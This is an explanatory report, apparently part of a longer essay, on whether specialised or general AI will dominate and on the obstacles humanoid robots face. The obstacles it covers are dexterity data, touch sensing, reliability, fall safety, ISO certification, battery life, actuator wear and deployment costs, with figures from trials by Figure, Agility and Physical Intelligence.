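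In the same year, the research firm Gartner forecast that by 2027 organisations would use small, task-specific models at least three times as much as general-purpose language models. Gartner sells advice to companies choosing software, and they have more reason to buy it when the choice is more complicated. Nvidia's interest in small models is less obvious, because it also sells chips for large ones. But it could sell more chips if cheap models put AI into the many products for which a large one is too expensive. Companies such as OpenAI have the opposite interest, since they earn more when customers send every step to a large model.

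### How to count a general model that does one job

Gartner's forecast could come true without small models doing most of the valuable work. For example, an agent might use a large model once to plan a task and a small model 100 times to carry out the steps. The small model would account for about 99% of the uses, but if each use of the large model cost 500 times as much, the large model would account for 83% of the spending. If the plan was the hard part, most people would probably say that the large model also did the more important work.

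The same problem affects products that restrict a general model to one job. An airline might give a general model its refund rules, connect it to the booking system and block every other subject. The customer sees a narrow product, but the model could write a poem or explain a contract if the airline let it, and the airline could turn it into a baggage assistant by changing its instructions and connections.

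If 100 companies each built a specialised product on the same general model, there would be 100 specialised systems if we counted products, but only one general system if we counted models. Someone who expects specialised software to dominate could cite the first count, and someone who expects general AI to take over could cite the second, even if they agreed about what will happen.

The first count supports Drexler's theory. He expected systems that are "differentiated (but not necessarily narrow)", and he used machine translation to show that a system can know a great deal about the world and still do a single job. By the second count, general models have already displaced many specialised ones in language tasks. A company that wants software to summarise complaints has little reason to train a new model from scratch. The specialised models that remain strong mostly work with other kinds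 of data or repeat the same small task a very large number of times.

Specialised products are likely to stay common however capable general models become, because customers want software that fits a particular job and doesn't do anything unexpected. Their survival is therefore poor evidence that human-level AI is far away. Better evidence would be specialised models that keep beating each new general model at ordinary office work, even when both have the same documents and tools. In the medical tests, specialised models don't consistently beat general ones.

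Better general models could even increase the number of specialised ones, just as cheap AI design could increase the number of custom-built machines. The AI service Drexler considered most important was the one that develops other services, and coding agents are beginning to do part of that job. If an agent could collect a hospital's records, train a small model on them and test it for $500 instead of $50,000, the break-even point in the earlier example would fall from five million requests to about 50,000, which the hospital would reach in less than two months.

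## Whether robots can learn human dexterity from data

General-purpose software learned many language tasks from text people had already written. Nobody has a comparable record of what people's hands do and feel when they button a shirt or dry a glass. Roboticists disagree about how much of this data a robot needs, how fast companies can collect it, and whether video alone would be enough. The answers affect how long specialised robots will do most of the work.

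### Why picking up a can is harder than sprinting

In August 2026, a humanoid called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, according to Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026). Bolt's record is 9.58 seconds, and the fastest robot at the previous year's games took more than 20. But humanoids at the 2026 games struggled to hammer nails, as Nature's *'Robot Olympics' reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) reports.

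Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that dancing is simpler than most tasks because "the floor doesn't do anything". Engineers can predict how a hard floor will push back on a robot's foot, but an object in a robot's hand moves and may change shape. A pillow sags, a bag of crisps crumples and water in a glass sloshes, and each change affects what the robot should do next.

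Even holding a glass still depends on something the robot can't easily see. If two fingers hold the glass from opposite sides, friction has to support its weight, so each finger must press with a force of at least

F = m × g / (2μ)

where m is the mass of the glass, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and μ measures how well the fingers grip the surface. A 300-gram glass needs about 3 newtons from each finger if μ is 0.5. If condensation lowers μ to 0.2, it needs more than 7. A robot that squeezes everything hard enough to hold a wet glass will crush a paper cup.

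In *Beyond Spectacle*, the roboticist Jonathan Roberts says the hardest part of a practical task is noticing that something has gone wrong and working out what to do next. In Beijing, the problems included a cable at the wrong angle, an object slightly out of reach and a package that shifted unexpectedly. Sprinting requires a robot to correct its balance constantly, but not to deal with problems such as finding a screw that rolled under a table.

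### What robots can learn in simulation

Developers teach robots to run and dance mostly in simulation. A physics program simulates thousands of copies of the robot, and reinforcement learning trains a controller by rewarding the movements that work. Engineers can make the controller tolerate small errors in the simulation by varying the robot's weight and the friction of the floor during training. They then copy the controller into the real robot.

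Jim Fan, a robotics researcher at Nvidia, calls a robot trained this way a "blind gymnast", because it can perform a difficult routine without perceiving its surroundings. Rodney Brooks (2026) similarly says in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that humanoids practise their acrobatics for one particular set of floors and walls, and couldn't wander through an unfamiliar house with towels on the floor, as a small child can.

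Simulation works much less well for handling objects. Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, explains that the result depends on exactly where surfaces touch, how they bend, and how microscopic roughness changes the friction between them. Engineers can't measure all of this accurately, so a simulation can look realistic and still be wrong. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

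### Where the 100,000 years come from

Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images that developers use to train a large vision-language model. A rough check using text alone gives a similar figure. At three-quarters of a word per token, the 15 trillion tokens in Llama 3's training data come to about 11.25 trillion words. Reading them at 240 words a minute, without stopping, would take about 89,000 years.

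A robot needs video paired with a record of the corresponding motor movements. Companies get this mainly through teleoperation, in which a person repeatedly guides the robot through a task such as folding a towel. The largest such dataset that Goldberg knew of in August 2025 contained about one year of recordings. The gap between that and 100,000 years is a factor of about 100,000.

The figure measures training data, not waiting time. Goldberg does say that at current collection rates a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years, but he uses this absurd date to argue for faster collection, and he expects general-purpose robots to become common eventually. If the largest dataset doubled in size every year, it would reach 100,000 years of recordings in about 17 years, or in five if it grew tenfold every year.

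It's also uncertain how much data robots need, and the amount could be far more or far less than 100,000 years' worth. A vision-language-action model has already learned from text and pictures what a teapot is, so it mainly needs robot data to learn how to move. Reading time is also a loose way to compare different kinds of data, because a minute of reading covers a few hundred words, while a minute of robot video contains more than a thousand images, most of them nearly identical.

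Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds another 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking, folding laundry or stacking cups. But these videos don't record motor movements, and software can't yet recover exact finger positions in three dimensions from a flat picture. Goldberg doesn't expect anyone to solve this in the foreseeable future.

### What a fleet of 10,000 robots would record

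Companies shipped more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, so a fleet of 10,000 is now plausible. The table shows how much data such a fleet would record.

| Recording time per robot | Data recorded by the fleet in a year | Time to record 100,000 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours a day, every day | 10,000 years | 10 years |
| 16 hours a day, every day | 6,700 years | 15 years |
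| 8 hours a day, 250 days a year | 2,300 years | 44 years |

But the total number of hours is a poor guide to what robots could learn. Factories already have about 5 million industrial robots. If each recorded eight hours a day, they would produce 100,000 years of data in about three weeks. That data wouldn't produce a general-purpose robot, because a welding arm that repeats the same seam all day makes almost the same recording each time.

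Variety in the training data matters because a model has to learn which differences to ignore. If all 1,000 of its examples show a robot folding the same blue shirt on the same table, it can't learn whether the colour and the table are important. With examples of 1,000 shirts in 1,000 homes, it can learn that the colour doesn't matter but the stiffness of the collar does. A fleet of robots in 10,000 homes would therefore collect much more useful data than the same fleet in one warehouse over the same number of hours.

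Goldberg points out that the best source of varied data would be general-purpose robots doing real work, but that nobody has such robots.

### Specialised robots that pay for their own training data

Goldberg proposes starting with robots that can already earn money at a limited job. Their makers would combine machine learning with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, such as using geometry to calculate the joint angles that put a gripper in a certain place. Engineers can test and repair each part of such a system separately. The data the robots record as they work improves their performance and helps them learn closely related jobs.

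Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, sells package-sorting machines. Over four years, the machines sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data, more than 20 times as much as the largest teleoperation dataset. The data helped Ambi teach the machines to stack packages too. They still drop a package a few times an hour, and people help when that happens. Goldberg's other example is Waymo, whose robot taxis also combine learning with older engineering methods.

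Ambi's progress from sorting to stacking is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a company could keep progressing this way until its robots were fully general. A machine that lifts parcels with suction cups could work for decades without producing any data about handling buttons. To teach robots finger skills, companies would need a series of profitable jobs that require those skills, and many such jobs are still too difficult for robots. Other roboticists would rather collect more data for humanoids directly, and The Robot Report describes the debate as heated.

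### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks thinks many humanoid companies are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he criticised Figure and Tesla for relying on video of people doing tasks. Tesla had workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded T-shirts or picked things up.

Supporters of this method point out that learning from huge amounts of data has already worked for speech, images and text. Brooks replies that in each case engineers first put the data into a form that kept the information people use. Speech software, for example, typically cuts a recording into frames of about 25 milliseconds and measures the strength of different frequencies in each. Much of this processing came from telephone engineers, who had to find out how far they could compress a voice before listeners stopped understanding it.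 People have never developed a similar way to record, transmit and replay touch, so nobody knows which measurements a robot would need.

The human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some respond to gentle pressure, and others to the tiny vibrations of an object that has started to slip. Muscles and tendons also sense force, but a video of a hand doesn't directly record any of these signals.

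Brooks cites as evidence a test from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles, drops a match and takes about four times as long. The test shows how much touch helps, but she still lights the match. She can feel forces in the rest of her hand and arm, and she has a lifetime of practice with normal touch. The test is therefore better evidence that touch speeds people up than that a machine can't be dexterous without it.

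Brooks also thinks the companies are training their robots to learn the wrong thing. The robots learn to go directly from current sensor readings to the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. For example, someone feeling for keys in a bag searches, grips and then pulls, and the same touch of metal calls for a different movement at each stage.

*Five new technology predictions for the next decade* records Brooks's March 2025 prediction that the dexterity of deployed robots would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He repeated this in January 2026, but added that their dexterity might improve markedly and still be pathetic. This makes the prediction hard to prove wrong. Slow robots with two-fingered grippers could load dishwashers and fill shelves all over the world while remaining far less dexterous than people. Brooks could therefore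 be right about hands even if companies sell millions of robots.

### The Humanoid Olympics

In September 2025, Benjie Holson, who then worked with Brooks at Robust AI and now works at OpenAI, also thought robots would need better senses. His *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, published that month, set 15 household tasks that he expected to require new techniques. Robots at the time learned from hundreds of demonstrations of an activity lasting 10 to 30 seconds. They usually had no sense of touch, could do little with their fingers except open and close them, and were accurate to within one to three centimetres.

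To win a medal, a team had to provide an uncut, normal-speed video of a robot doing the task by itself in no more than ten times as long as Holson took. He told Scientific American (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*) that he thought it might be a year or 18 months before robots could do the hardest tasks. On 22 December, about three and a half months after he set the tasks, Physical Intelligence announced that it had done ten of them. The table shows who had done each task by January 2026.

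| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: IHMC Robotics | Self-closing push door: nobody | Self-closing pull door: Physical Intelligence |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang up a dress shirt: nobody |
| Tools | Clean a window: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Use a key: Physical Intelligence, in an easier version |
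| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog-waste bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange by hand: nobody |
| Wet work | Wipe a worktop: Physical Intelligence | Clean peanut butter off the gripper: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

Holson had wanted someone to drop the keys into the robot's hand, so that it would have to find and turn the right one without putting them down. Physical Intelligence's robot picked the key up from a table instead. It also peeled an orange, but it needed a metal tool, which broke the rules. Scientific American counts the orange and so gives the total as 11. The dress shirt was impossible because the robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve.

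The robots had no force sensors. Instead, Physical Intelligence put cameras on their wrists, close enough to the fingers to show the gripper's rubber bending and the object changing shape. When a robot spread peanut butter, the cameras showed how far the knife pressed into the bread. Holson had thought that this task and the one with the key would require force sensing, and he now says he "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. This is strong evidence against Brooks's view that visual data can't be enough, at least for slow tasks in which the camera can see the point of contact.

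The success rate was much less impressive. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that, on average, the robots succeeded 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through the tasks. According to Understanding AI, they took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks. A medal requires only one good video, and a robot that succeeds 52% of the time has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts.

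Physical Intelligence also had to train its model on each task. Most tasks took less than nine hours of data, and the sock took 176 successful demonstrations. For comparison, the company gave the same kind of training to an ordinary vision-language model that hadn't first learned from a large collection of robot data. That model couldn't do any of the tasks and on average got only 9% of the way through. Data from other robot tasks therefore seems to have helped a great deal, which supports the case for collecting it on a large scale.

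In April 2026, a robot from the Chinese company Xingdong Era was reported to have peeled an orange by hand, 35% faster than Physical Intelligence's robot had with a tool (GMT8 Press, *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics*, 2026). If the report is correct, only two of the original tasks and the harder version of the key task remain, though Holson doesn't seem to have confirmed the result publicly.

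### Holson's harder tasks

In January 2026, Holson set another 15 tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. They include catching a thrown egg, putting a cover on a duvet, hammering in a nail and sorting a hand of poker cards while holding it. Many require speed, strength or several fingers, so watching a gripper's rubber bend may not be enough. A hammer can twist in the robot's grip and miss the nail before a slow controller reacts.

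More than seven months later, Understanding AI could find no announcement that anyone had solved any of them. This is weaker evidence than a series of failed attempts would be, because companies may have had other priorities. But humanoids had trouble with nails in Beijing, which suggests that at least one of the tasks was still difficult in August.

The first set of tasks nevertheless led Holson to revise his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six. His estimate is a minimum, so it doesn't contradict Brooks, but someone who expected dexterity to barely improve for a decade should probably give some weight to how soon robots managed those tasks.

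### Other ways to teach robots about contact

Researchers can collect touch data, which video lacks, without waiting for a perfect artificial hand. At MIT, Pulkit Agrawal's group attached a robot hand to a glove, about ten centimetres from the wearer's own hand. The wearer's fingers move the robot's fingers, which have touch sensors, and the wearer feels some of the forces on the robot's joints. The system can record the movements together with the touch measurements. Brooks considers this a step forward, but still far from capturing everything a human hand senses.

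Some companies seem to be adding touch sensors. In early 2026, Figure said that its new Helix 02 system used touch sensors and cameras in the robot's palms, according to Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*. Figure says the system can carry out a four-minute task with 61 actions without human control. If touch sensors turn out to be essential, companies can add them, so Brooks's criticism of the data they collected in 2025 may not apply to the data they collect in 2030. Holson points out that the sensors are still more expensive and delicate than cameras.

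Workers who wear sensors, like Asimov's cleaners, can collect data in real homes and factories without a robot. If the sensors measured pressure as well as movement, the data would include some of what Brooks says is missing. But a robot can't simply copy a human hand's movements, because its own hand has a different shape and strength. One prosthetics company has a way around this because it sells the same hand to people and to robot makers. Its founder told the Associated Press (*Humanoid robots showcase skills at Ancient Olympia*) that data from the people who wear the hand could speed up robot development.

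Data factories, where many people teleoperate robots all day, can provide huge numbers of exact motor recordings, but the operators usually can't feel what the robot touches. A robot that only copies them can't do better than a person working without touch, although it could improve by practising and learning from its own results.

World models, which LeCun favours, might reduce the real practice robots need by letting them rehearse actions using predicted results. But a world model trained only on video would also lack data about touch. It might predict how a glass looks as it slips, but not how hard the fingers were pressing. Brooks is especially scathing about plans to learn world models from video games, because the games already contain physics programs that developers could use directly.

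General-purpose AI, such as the GPT-6 Astra model that painted with a robotic arm, could take over the planning. Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that robotics companies should concentrate on tasks of five to ten minutes, and he expects general AI companies to solve longer ones. This division may not work well if a robot discovers something during one step that changes the whole plan. For example, someone assembling a cupboard may find that a panel is warped and have to reorder the remaining steps. Robots also need to remember what they have done. Physical Intelligence introduced a memory system in March 2026 for tasks longer than ten minutes.

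None of this improves a robot's hands. A planner may produce the right steps for replacing a watch battery, but the job still fails if the gripper can't pick up the screws.

### New objects and unfamiliar places

Learning to do a task in one place is much easier than learning to do it anywhere. Holson warns that Physical Intelligence's robots might fail if the table, the lighting or the sock were different. He says each step towards a more general skill seems to take about ten times as much data.

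On that basis, the eight hours of data for one kind of sock would become 80 hours for many kinds of sock, 800 for many tables and lighting conditions, and 8,000 for homes in general. If 100 household tasks each needed 8,000 hours and no data for one task could be used for another, the total would be 800,000 hours, or about 91 years of recordings. This is an enormous amount to collect by teleoperation, but less than a thousandth of Goldberg's 100,000 years. Ten thousand robots could record it in two 40-hour weeks if they were already in enough different homes and people could control them well enough to do the tasks.

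Holson's factor of ten is only a rule of thumb, and three steps may not be enough. With five steps, the same 100 tasks would need about 9,100 years of recordings. But tasks probably overlap a lot, because a robot that has learned to pull a sock through itself has also learned something about sleeves. The amount of overlap may matter more than how many hours of data companies collect. If each new task continues to need less data than the last, robots could become general-purpose within a few years of intensive collection, but if each needs almost as much, they will spread from one profitable task to the next, as specialised machines do.

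A warehouse robot made by the Chinese company Galbot could not generalise to new products, so Galbot had to train it to pick up each one the warehouse added. A reporter for Understanding AI watched the robot in a pharmaceutical warehouse in May 2026, where it took boxes off a shelf and dropped them into a chute. It took about 40 seconds per box, though Galbot says newer installations are twice as fast.

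If this training takes two hours of a person's time, and that person could pick 300 boxes an hour by hand, the training takes as much labour as picking 600 boxes. The warehouse would recover that time in 12 days for a painkiller that sells 50 boxes a day, but for a rare medicine that sells 50 boxes a year it would take 12 years, even if the robot cost nothing to run.

A warehouse can give the robot only the popular products and leave the rest to people, but Understanding AI argues that conventional automation already does most of the tasks that justify hours of training for each object. A family home may contain thousands of different objects, and nobody will spend two hours teaching a robot to pick up each new toy.

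## Reliability, safety and cost: what separates a demonstration from a working robot

Hindustan Times points out that a robot that can do a task once is much easier to make than one that can do it hundreds of times a day for years. A video only has to show one success, but an employer also needs to know how often the robot will fail, whether it could hurt someone, how long its parts will last and how much it will cost to install.

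### How small error rates add up

Suppose a robot makes each movement correctly with probability p, and one mistake doesn't make another more likely. Its chance of making n movements in a row without a mistake is pⁿ.

| Success rate per movement | Chance of a faultless 50-movement job | Chance of a faultless 1,000-movement shift | Average mistakes in 10,000 movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60.5% | 0.004% | 100 |
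| 99.9% | 95.1% | 36.8% | 10 |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 90.5% | 1 |
| 99.995% | 99.8% | 95.1% | 0.5 |

To have a 95% chance of completing a shift of 1,000 movements without a mistake, a robot must average no more than about one mistake in 20,000 movements. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) assume a robot makes 10,000 movements a day. They call 99% reliability a technical feat, but it would mean 100 mistakes a day, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital.

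The calculation underestimates how often robots that can correct themselves will succeed. If a robot gets 1% of its movements wrong but notices and fixes nine out of ten of those mistakes, it would finish the 50-movement job about 95% of the time. Better recovery can help as much as a tenfold improvement in accuracy. It helps when a towel slips out of the gripper, but not when the robot drops a glass, scratches a car door or doesn't notice that anything went wrong.

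Mistakes may also come in clusters. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that reflections and dust can disrupt a factory robot's perception, so a robot might work all morning without error, then fail repeatedly once sunlight reaches the conveyor. At the same average error rate, clustered mistakes produce more faultless shifts than the table suggests, but also some very bad ones.

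A person has to fix the mistakes that a robot can't. If each fix takes five minutes, ten robots making 1,000 movements each per shift would need 500 minutes of help at 99% reliability, more than one person can give in eight hours. At 99.9%, they would need 50 minutes. Sparenblek and colleagues say early deployments often need one person for every one to three robots, and put the commercial threshold at one for every five or ten. If that person costs $30 an hour, supervision adds $15 an hour per robot when they oversee two robots, and $3 when they oversee ten. Even $3 is more than the $2 an hour that Roland Berger projects for operating an advanced humanoid.

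### Falls and emergency stops

A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its balance, so a fault or a power cut can make it fall. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. Their makers say they know of no deaths or serious injuries, although one humanoid kicked a small child during a performance in China. This is only mildly reassuring, because companies have mostly kept large walking robots away from people.

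Brooks explains why a falling humanoid can be more dangerous than its weight alone would make it. People have springy tendons that store energy from one step and return it in the next. Most humanoids are stiff, and their motors put in a lot of energy to recover when they start to tip. Normally the legs release that energy into the ground over the next few hundred milliseconds. If the robot falls anyway, its legs have nothing to push against and can swing fast enough to injure anyone they hit.

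The danger increases quickly with size. Brooks points out that doubling every dimension of a robot makes it eight times as heavy, and says it then needs eight times as much energy to move in the same way. The energy of the fall itself grows even faster, because the weight also falls further. A toppling robot releases roughly

E = m × g × h

where m is its mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the height of its centre of mass. Doubling every dimension multiplies this by 16.

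Real robots don't scale up in proportion, though. Unitree's G1 is about 1.2 metres tall and weighs 35 kilograms, while Tesla's Optimus is about 1.7 metres tall and weighs 57 kilograms, according to Jacobs in *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*. A G1 enlarged in proportion to Optimus's height would weigh about 100 kilograms. If each robot's centre of mass is halfway up, a falling G1 releases about 210 joules and a falling Optimus about 480, as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from almost five metres. Brooks thinks manufacturers are making light robots because they recognise the danger. But a light robot can't carry much or hold up an elderly person, and elderly care is one of the main arguments for humanoids.

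The emergency stop on an industrial robot cuts the power to its motors, which could make a balancing robot fall on the person who pressed the button. Brooks's former company, Rethink Robotics, had a milder version of this problem with its Baxter and Sawyer robots, whose arms could have dropped onto someone. Its engineers designed a circuit in which the current from each unpowered motor acted as a strong brake. Similar brakes might hold a humanoid's legs still, but a robot caught in mid-step would topple anyway. The founder of Neura Robotics told Mint that the company's 80-kilogram humanoid collapses onto itself if it can't recover its balance. That should keep the fall away from people nearby, if it works after every kind of fault.

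Robots that can't fall have killed people too. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) describes the death of Kenji Urada, a Japanese maintenance worker, in 1981. Opening the fence would have cut the robot's power, but he climbed over it and accidentally started the arm. In 1984 an American worker crossed a safety rail to clean up scrap metal, and the back of a robot crushed him. Fences work only if people stay outside them, but a fence around a fixed arm at least has a simple purpose, which is to stop the machine before anyone can reach it. A company can also fence in a walking robot, but then it loses much of the benefit of a robot that can share people's workplaces.

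### The missing safety standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. According to ISO's proposal, of the existing standards, ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving around, ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks but excludes machines that balance, and ISO 13482 covers service robots but not industrial workplaces.

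Current safety rules put duties on several companies. ISO (2025) treats an industrial robot as an incomplete machine, so whoever installs it has to make the whole workstation safe. In the United States, the R15.08 standards for mobile industrial robots have separate parts for the robot, the system it belongs to and the company that uses it, and the part for users came out in 2026, according to ANSI. A laboratory recognised by the American workplace safety regulator may also test a robot at the site. Sparenblek and colleagues report that Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, has passed such a test, but that no company has certification for unrestricted use in warehouses or factories.

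ISO 25785-1 was a working draft in June 2025. By June 2026 it had become a committee draft and ISO had begun consulting on it. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, expects publication around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. Sparenblek and colleagues expected the standard to be published earlier, with the first certifications following in late 2026 or early 2027. Franklin's date is more believable because she is involved in the work and the date matches the project's 36-month schedule.

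The bank also says certification typically takes 18 to 36 months for each model. A manufacturer that started only after publication in May 2028 would finish between November 2029 and May 2031, but many will work from the drafts instead. In a comment on Brooks's article, someone writing for the makers of Digit called 24 months a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely leave its enclosure, which would be the autumn of 2027 if counted from September 2025.

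Even if published, the standard would apply only to workplaces that restrict public access, so it wouldn't cover homes, shops or hospital wards. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A second part will have to deal with how companies fit robots into particular jobs. Franklin points out that standards aren't laws, but manufacturers have to follow them if customers or regulators demand certification.

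China may move faster. In August 2026 its industry ministry proposed setting at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, including ways to test and grade their abilities, according to Xinhua. In June the ministry had launched a programme aimed at putting humanoids into regular use in representative settings by the end of 2026.

### Certifying a learned controller

A safety engineer can check a traditional robot's rules one by one, such as the rule that the arm loses power when the gate opens. A learned controller uses millions or billions of numbers to turn camera images into movements, and nobody can list all the situations it might meet. John Black of Brain Corp told NDTV that such systems are "non-deterministic" and "a black box". Engineers can make a neural network give the same output for the same input, but a camera almost never produces exactly the same image twice. The problem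 is real, although Black has an interest in the comparison because his company makes robots for narrow jobs such as floor cleaning.

Proving a robot safe by testing alone would take a very long time. In February 2026, Mantis Robotics (2026) announced certification of an industrial arm that can work at high speed without a fence. Its safety functions meet performance level d, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show this by testing with 95% confidence, a company would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure, such as 1,000 robots working 3,000 hours each. A major software update could make much of that evidence outdated.

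Companies can avoid certifying the whole learned controller by adding a simpler safety system that can override it. When sensors on the robot or around the room detect a person, the safety system slows or stops the robot. This works well for the Mantis arm because stopping it is safe. A walking robot needs balance control even to stand still, so its safety system must also guarantee that the balance control keeps working. If the balance controller is learned, the company still has to certify a learned controller.

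### Batteries and wear

Most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, while shifts last eight to twelve, according to the consultancy McKinsey in *Humanoid robots: Crossing the chasm from concept to commercial reality*. In January 2026, Brooks described their battery life as minutes rather than hours, perhaps because he was thinking of different models or heavier work. A robot that works for three hours and then charges for one is available 75% of the time, so a factory would need four to keep three working. Battery packs that someone can swap in a few minutes would mostly solve this.

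Humanoids also typically lose about 90% of their electricity as heat, according to Sparenblek and colleagues. A robot that drained a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery, the size in the newest Optimus, in three hours would give off almost 700 watts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater. Heat speeds up wear in joints that already carry heavy, repetitive loads.

Industrial customers want machines to average at least 20,000 to 60,000 hours between failures. Sparenblek and colleagues report about 10,000 hours in laboratory or light-duty tests for robots that rely on early Chinese actuators, the motorised units that move the joints. They estimate a 50% chance that at least one actuator will fail within a few hundred hours of real work.

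The number of joints makes this much harder. Suppose each actuator averages 10,000 hours between failures, and a robot has 28, as the second-generation Optimus does. One of them would fail every 357 hours on average, with an even chance of a failure within 248 hours, or 31 eight-hour shifts. The newest Optimus has another 50 actuators in its hands, which would reduce the 248 hours to 89. For a robot with 28 actuators to average 20,000 hours between failures, each actuator would have to average 560,000. Tesla's own actuators may last much longer than 10,000 hours, but a robot with 28 of them would still fail 28 times as often as a single actuator.

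A robot with fewer moving parts can last a long time. One of Rethink's legless Sawyer robots had run for 35,236 hours when an Oregon factory shut it down in late 2025. One robot is weak evidence of how long the average one lasts, but no walking humanoid has worked long enough to match those hours.

Small parts matter as much as motors. A wire that met Reflex's target of 20 million bends would last eight years at 10,000 bends a day, 250 days a year. That is the top of the five-to-eight-year working life that Sparenblek and colleagues give as the industry's target. Maintenance should ideally cost no more than 5 to 10% of the robot's price each year, or $1,250 to $2,500 for a $25,000 robot. Replacing one expensive hand could easily use up several years of that budget.

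### What it costs to put a robot to work

Ani Kelkar, a partner at McKinsey, estimates that about $20 of every $100 that companies spend on deploying robots pays for the machine. The other $80 goes on installation and on safety systems that protect people from fast, heavy equipment, according to Jacobs. At that ratio, halving the robot's price in a $100,000 deployment saves $10,000, while halving everything else saves $40,000.

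Kelkar is describing robots in general. Humanoids could in theory avoid some of these costs because they weigh less, but Agility's robots at one car-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage. A cage costs the same however cheap the robot is, so falling robot prices won't reduce this safety cost.

McKinsey sets four conditions for wide use and thinks humanoids have to meet all of them.

| Condition | Where humanoids are now | What wide use requires |
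|---|---|---|
| Safety without fences | Digit works in partly separated areas at Amazon | Approved work among people |
| Running time | Two to four hours per charge | A full shift of eight to 12 hours |
| Dexterity and mobility | Simple grasps in controlled conditions | Reliable handling in changing surroundings |
| Cost | $150,000 to $500,000 for a typical prototype | $20,000 to $50,000 |

Unitree has sold humanoids for under $10,000, far below McKinsey's target. But McKinsey says they have limited safety features and can carry almost nothing, which makes them better suited to research and demonstrations.

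McKinsey thinks companies should solve safety first, then running time. It expects that limited dexterity won't prevent early uses such as carrying boxes. This order makes sense for robots that will work among people. A company that keeps its robots in a cage can put off the hardest safety work, and will care more about whether they are faster and more reliable than a conveyor.

### What humanoids have done at work

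Figure's trial at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, has the most detailed results. Over 11 months ending in November 2025, Figure 02 robots worked for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 sheet-metal parts, according to Sparenblek and colleagues. That is about one part every 50 seconds. The bank reports a placement accuracy above 99% in each shift, which would allow up to 900 misplaced parts over the trial.

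The trial shows that a humanoid can repeat one job for months. But the bank presents the results without any outside check, and doesn't say how often people had to step in or how fast a human worker does the same job. The trial also covered a single task in a controlled setting, so it gives little evidence of how the robot would perform at other tasks or in other settings. Showing performance level d would take about 2,400 times as much testing as the trial's 1,250 hours.

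Agility has deployed hundreds of Digit robots to pick up and move items in warehouses, Jacobs reports, and its customers include Amazon and the car-parts supplier Schaeffler. Digit's site approval gives it the best outside evidence of safety, but the approval doesn't measure how much work the robot does. Agility's chief technology officer says moving boxes in controlled settings is feasible, but current systems are too unreliable for complex jobs such as a household butler's. His caution is more convincing because he has good reason to promote humanoids.

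Hyundai is trialling Boston Dynamics' Atlas, according to NDTV, which gives no hours, speed or error rate. In the same article, Chris Matthieu, whose company makes cameras for robots, says that most humanoids people see are remotely controlled or follow very specific paths. Trials will be much more informative when companies publish how many items a robot handles per hour and how many minutes of human help it needs.

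### What a specialised robot avoids

Every robot wears out, makes mistakes and needs maintenance, but engineers designing a specialised robot can leave out many of the parts that cause trouble. An arm bolted to the floor can't fall over and doesn't need a battery. A packing machine with six joints has fewer things to break than a humanoid with 78, and if the boxes always arrive in the same place, ordinary rules can control it. Engineers can also test it on the few kinds of object it will handle.

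Specialised systems still have installation costs. Fences, conveyors and custom fittings probably account for much of Kelkar's $80. Avoiding these costs could be a general-purpose robot's biggest advantage, but it would first need to be safe around people and reliable enough to work without the workplace being rebuilt for it.

A robot's motors and wires wear less in a home, but toddlers, pets and stairs make safety harder to ensure. Hindustan Times expects robots to begin with low-value, low-intensity work, perhaps around the home, where a machine might fold clothes for an hour a day instead of running through three shifts. Sparenblek and colleagues expect American regulators to approve humanoids for warehouses in 2027 but for homes only in the 2030s, because no dedicated approval process exists and privacy and liability questions remain open.

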